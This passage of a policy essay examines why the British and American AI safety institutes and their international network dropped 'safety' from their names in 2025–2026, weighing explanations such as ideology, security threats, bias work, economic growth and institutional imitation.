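| A new government's ideology | Partly, in the United States | Names and remits change together, soon after a change of government |
| Growing cyber and biological danger | Yes, in Britain | The best-informed governments choose "security" |
| Shedding disputed subjects | Yes, in Britain | Bias leaves the remit when "safety" leaves the name |
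| Investment and growth | Yes, in Britain and the United States | Governments that want AI investment avoid "safety" |
| Protecting the body | No | A threatened body changes its name but keeps its work |
| Keeping the United States in the network | No | The network follows the American change, and the Americans then do more |
| Copying | No | New names resemble earlier ones |
| Promoting AI to the public | Yes, for "Super Intelligence" | Names change but remits do not |

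### A new government's ideology

Trump's officials openly disliked the idea of AI safety. Vance told the Paris summit that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", as Tech Brew (2025) reported, and Lutnick renamed the American institute less than four months later. Rachovitsa (2025) reports in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* that NIST told the institute's scientific partners to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them.

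*Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) makes the fullest case for this explanation. It describes two visions of AI governance, one concerned with long-term risks and public accountability, the other with innovation, speed and global competition, and argues that Lutnick moved the institute from the first to the second. It also points out that in March 2025 OpenAI had asked for the institute to become a single "front door" to the government.

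In an analysis of 10,068 public comments on the planned AI Action Plan, 41% of submissions from large technology companies supported faster development with fewer restrictions, while close to 94% of civil society respondents focused on the public interest and responsible AI. These figures show whose wishes the new name suited, but not why Lutnick chose it, and 41% is a minority even among the companies. The "front door" role wasn't much of a change, since Biden had already made the institute the main point of contact for developers.

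Carvão, a Harvard fellow and former IBM executive, had been milder a month earlier, the day after the announcement. He thought the centre kept some of the institute's core objectives and described the new emphasis as "secure innovation". The centre's duties did not change between his two articles, so the difference lies in how much weight he gave each duty.

MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, quotes its president, Brad Carson, as saying that the institute's core mission survived the change of name because lawmakers, industry and the public supported it. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* also describes the body's primary role as "more or less the same". Carson had a reason to sound pleased, since he was asking Congress to give the centre more resources, but he was right that the testing would continue.

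Carson was mostly describing the testing, while Carvão and colleagues were mostly describing the government's attitude to industry and regulation. Lutnick kept the testing and added duties to resist foreign regulation, so each reading is right about part of the institute's remit. But only the shift in priorities helps explain the new name, because an institute doesn't need a new name to continue the same work.

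Ideology alone does not easily explain the American change, for two reasons. In late May 2025, officials were still planning to keep "Safety" in the name. And MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit* reports that Jay Obernolte had proposed dropping the word while Biden was president, in a 2024 bill that would have created a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability". The American Institute of Physics' summary of the bill, *AI Advancement and Reliability Act*, lists one Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors, so some Democrats could accept a name without "safety" before Trump returned.

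That bill kept "safety" in its statement of purpose. Obernolte's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) does not, which suggests that the word became harder to use between the two bills.

Outside the United States, ideology explains much less. The summits dropped "safety" from their title while Biden and Sunak were still in office. Labour kept the British institute's original name for its first seven months in government. South Korea's institute kept "safety" in its name after the governing party changed in 2025, although that name is written into statute and so is harder to change.

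### Growing danger

In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle gave the dangers of AI as a reason for the British name change. He cited the institute's findings on chemistry, biology and weak safeguards, and thought it "almost certain" that AI's dangerous capabilities would keep improving. Criminals were already using AI, and in one case attackers imitated bank officials on a live video call and stole $25 million.

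Germany's choice fits the explanation fairly well. Its government acted in 2026, when new models had become much better at hacking, and put "security" in the name.

Evidence about AI's risks does not explain the American name changes well. The American and British institutes had tested models together in late 2024, so officials in both countries had much the same evidence, but Lutnick chose "Standards and Innovation". By autumn 2026 the evidence of cyber danger was far stronger, but Trump's order added "Super Intelligence" to the centre's name without changing the risks in its remit. Australia chose "safety" for an institute that works on cyber threats.

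Danger also doesn't explain why Britain had to change the word. The institute's founding document had used "safety" to cover chemical weapons and cyber-attacks, so ministers could have told the institute to concentrate on these threats under its old name. Kyle's Munich speech even contained a good argument for keeping "safety". He said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and that his scientists wanted to understand how it could happen. An AI system that escapes its developer's control is a safety problem even when no criminal or foreign state is involved.

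### Bias and freedom of speech

Kyle's other main reason was that the institute should stay out of political arguments. Its staff were not deciding what counted as bias or looking into freedom of speech, he said, because they were scientists: "They are not politicians – nor should they be."

This explanation matches names to remits more closely than the others do. Both Britain and the United States dropped bias from their institutes' work when they dropped "safety" from the names. Japan's testing guide still includes fairness, India's institute still has projects on bias, and both countries have kept "safety". The exception is NIST's consortium, which lost the word in 2026 but gained a task group that deals partly with bias. The explanation also does little to explain the network's change of name, since the network's joint tests were never mainly about bias.

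Critics of the British change accepted this reason but objected to the result. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation in London, who warned that the decision could leave "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed". The AI Safety Institute had previously invited grant applications on bias and the manipulation of public opinion, so it had done more than name these subjects in a founding document. Meyer asked the government who would take them over but received no answer before his article appeared, though Kyle later pointed to other programmes in his department.

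The decision to rule out work on freedom of speech is harder to explain. Since it didn't change what the institute did, ministers were presumably trying to reassure somebody, perhaps British voters, since Kyle said the new name matched what most people would expect of such an institute. Another likely audience is American officials who regarded work on bias and misinformation as censorship, though nobody in the British government has said so.

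### Investment and growth

The UK government put "unleash growth" in the title of its press release. Bloomberg Law's *UK Revamps AI Strategy Following Vance's Push for Tech Dominance* (2025) quotes Kyle as saying, "This is a technology we need to supercharge, not suppress." A month earlier, the government had published plans for AI in public services, and TechRadar repeats TechCrunch's finding that the document never used the words "harm", "safety" or "threat". Lutnick went further and put "Innovation" in the American centre's name.

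Thian's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* links the British change to these plans. Kyle argued that companies adopt AI only if they trust it, so an institute that makes AI more secure also helps the economy. In Munich, he promised that the institute's tests would not be a barrier to the market or a "blocker to innovation".

Charlton made almost the same economic argument in Australia when he opened an institute with "safety" in its name. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and India also want AI investment and kept the word, so a government that wants growth can evidently choose either name.

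The partnership with Anthropic, which ministers announced on the same day, is weak evidence for the growth explanation. Anthropic had let the institute test its models under the old name and has always presented itself as concerned with safety, so it is hard to believe that it needed the word removed before signing. Ministers probably announced the partnership and the new name together to tell a story about security and prosperity. Growth better explains "Innovation" in the American name, which is a fairly direct signal to companies that the centre means to help them.

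### Protecting a body from its new masters

The American institute may have needed a new name to survive. In February 2025, Tech Brew reported that the Trump administration was about to gut it, but it narrowly escaped DOGE's cuts. Its supporters had already begun defending it in terms the new administration might like. Brookings argued that preserving it would help the United States compete with China after the success of DeepSeek's models.

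On this view, the institute got an acceptable name so that its testers could keep working. That fits quite well with what followed, since the centre kept its place in NIST, its $10 million budget and its voluntary agreements with developers. MeriTalk notes that it survived the change of administration with a new name and mission statement. The name that officials planned in May, "Center for AI Safety and Leadership", would have served the same purpose by adding "Leadership", a word Trump's supporters liked, to "Safety", which they disliked.

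But no official has described the change this way, and the institute might have survived without a new name. Axios reported that both Republicans and Democrats considered it important.

The new name may have helped the centre survive, but it protected little else. In 2026 the White House removed the centre's director after four days and restricted what it published, even though Trump's own commerce secretary had announced the name. The need for protection also doesn't explain Britain's change of name well, because its institute had far more money and faced no known threat to its survival.

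### Keeping the United States in the network

According to an article Rachovitsa published in November 2025, Britain and the United States suggested renaming the network, but the proposal was rejected. The network renamed itself the following month, at a meeting the United States hosted.

The director of South Korea's institute resisted the turn away from safety. "We are doing science – and safety risks don't suddenly disappear," he said, as quoted by Rachovitsa. The members who disagreed with London and Washington may have given way because, without the Americans, the network would have lost one of the two institutes with the best access to unreleased models.

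Several facts fit this explanation. The United States took no recorded part in the agent exercise of July 2025, when the network still had "safety" in its name, but it helped shape the joint guidance on testing after the change. Most members that used "safety" in their own names kept it, as one would expect if they had changed the shared name as a concession rather than because they had changed their minds.

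However, the Americans had not left. They attended the Vancouver meeting in July 2025 under the old name and agreed to host the next one, and there is no public record of them threatening to leave. Britain had also supported a new name, and nobody thought it was about to leave, so the two most powerful members may simply have asked for the change a second time and got it. The official explanation doesn't help to decide between these accounts.

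### Three ways of copying

Sociologists have a well-known theory of why organisations in the same field grow alike. DiMaggio and Powell (2000), in *The iron cage revisited institutional isomorphism and collective rationality in organizational fields*, a reprint of an article from 1983, describe three routes:

- **Coercive:** an organisation conforms because others, especially those it depends on for money or other resources, put pressure on it.
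- **Mimetic:** an organisation with unclear goals or uncertain technology imitates others.
- **Normative:** members of a profession take the same ideas and standards into every organisation they work for.

*Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) illustrates the first with WNET, a public television station in New York. After the Reagan administration cut its government funding, the station came under pressure to conform to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington. Consultants then recommended a more centralised structure, which made the station look like any other broadcaster.

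#### Pressure

The American institute was in much the same position as WNET in 2025, so this explanation largely overlaps with the one about protection. Britain's dependence is less direct. Its institute needs access to models made by American companies, and the British government wants good relations with Washington. Meyer thinks Britain was "falling into lockstep" with Trump, Bloomberg Law describes the change as part of an effort to align with the United States, and Rachovitsa agrees.

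The timing looks suspicious, since Kyle announced the new name three days after the Paris summit. Politico found that wording changes on the institute's website matched themes in Vance's speech, according to Tech Brew. In one such edit, described by Rachovitsa, language about keeping the public safe and secure replaced a reference to "public accountability".

But three days is little time to reorganise a government institute. Kyle also announced a new team with the Home Office and work with a defence laboratory, and officials must have started preparing those before Vance spoke, although they could have rewritten a few web pages in an afternoon. Trump's election is a more plausible influence than Vance's speech, because it gave British officials three months to think about what the new administration would want.

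Britain also renamed its institute before the United States did, so it could not have been following an American example. It may have been guessing what Washington would like, but if so, the guess was slightly wrong, because Trump's officials were still planning to use "Safety" three months later.

#### Imitation

Imitation explains the spread of the word "safety" much better than its disappearance. In 2023 nobody was sure what a government should do about advanced AI, and Britain offered a model that others could copy, including the name. The American, Japanese, South Korean, Canadian and Indian institutes all took the name "AI Safety Institute" or something very close to it, as did Australia's in 2025.

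The later names don't seem to be copied from one another, since Britain, the United States and the network each replaced "safety" with a different word or phrase. France had used *sécurité* shortly before Britain chose "security", but there is no sign that Britain was following France. Germany's name looks most like an imitation, since it contains both the old British word and the new one. H.R. 9363 would bring the American name closer to the British one, though probably by coincidence.

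#### Shared professional norms

Staff move between institutes, use the same British software and write guidance together. According to the theory, this should make their work more alike, and their testing methods have converged. The network's new name also sounds like one technical staff would choose.

Still, ministers and presidents chose the national institutes' names. The South Korean director's remark also shows that a tester can defend the word "safety" on purely scientific grounds. Some of the Australian institute's staff came from the British one, yet the Australian institute kept "safety" in its name.

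The theory therefore fits the institutes' methods better than their names. It predicts that organisations in a field will become more alike, but the institutes' names have diverged since 2024.

### Promoting the technology to the public

The change to "Super Intelligence" is the easiest to explain, because Trump had openly complained about how "artificial" sounded. The centre got its new name as a side effect and kept the same remit, as one would expect if the objection was only to the word.

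It is reasonable to infer that Trump was also responding to AI's unpopularity. Whether or not he was, the order is not evidence of why governments drop "safety", because the American centre had dropped the word from its name more than a year earlier.

British ministers also hoped that a "revitalised" institute would raise public confidence in AI and get more people to use it. It isn't obvious that the word "security" does this better than "safety". Someone who worries about a medical chatbot would probably find an AI Safety Institute more reassuring, though "security" may appeal more to people who worry about crime and terrorism. The British government has published no polling on which word the public preferred.

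### What so few cases can settle

The five name changes since February 2025 are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because Trump's administration made three of them, Britain made one, and both governments had asked for the fifth. *Position* treats the renamings of the British and American institutes as having independent causes, which is doubtful because both governments wanted the same change to their shared network's name.

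Only two governments changed their institutes' names, and there are eight explanations, so some combination of them could fit almost any outcome. The countries that kept "safety" provide a check, but they differ from Britain and the United States in other ways, as their institutes are mostly smaller and few have access to unreleased models. Their governments may have kept the word on principle, or the institutes may have been too small for anyone to care about the name.

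In Britain, several possible causes came within a few months of one another: Trump won the American election, the institute reported more dangerous capabilities in AI models, and the government launched its plans for growth. Concern about danger and a wish to stop work on bias explain the new name equally well, and Kyle gave both reasons in the same speech. Pressure from Washington explains it about as well, but that explanation rests on inference. Dated internal papers could rule out Trump's return as a cause if they showed that officials had settled on "security" before the election in November 2024.

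Ideology and protection are the hardest explanations to separate for the American change of June 2025, because either would have led to a name that Trump's officials liked. They differ mainly in who wanted the name. A political appointee might have imposed it on the institute, or the institute's defenders might have offered it to help the institute survive. Someone removed "Safety" from the planned name in the last few days before the announcement, but the public record doesn't show who.
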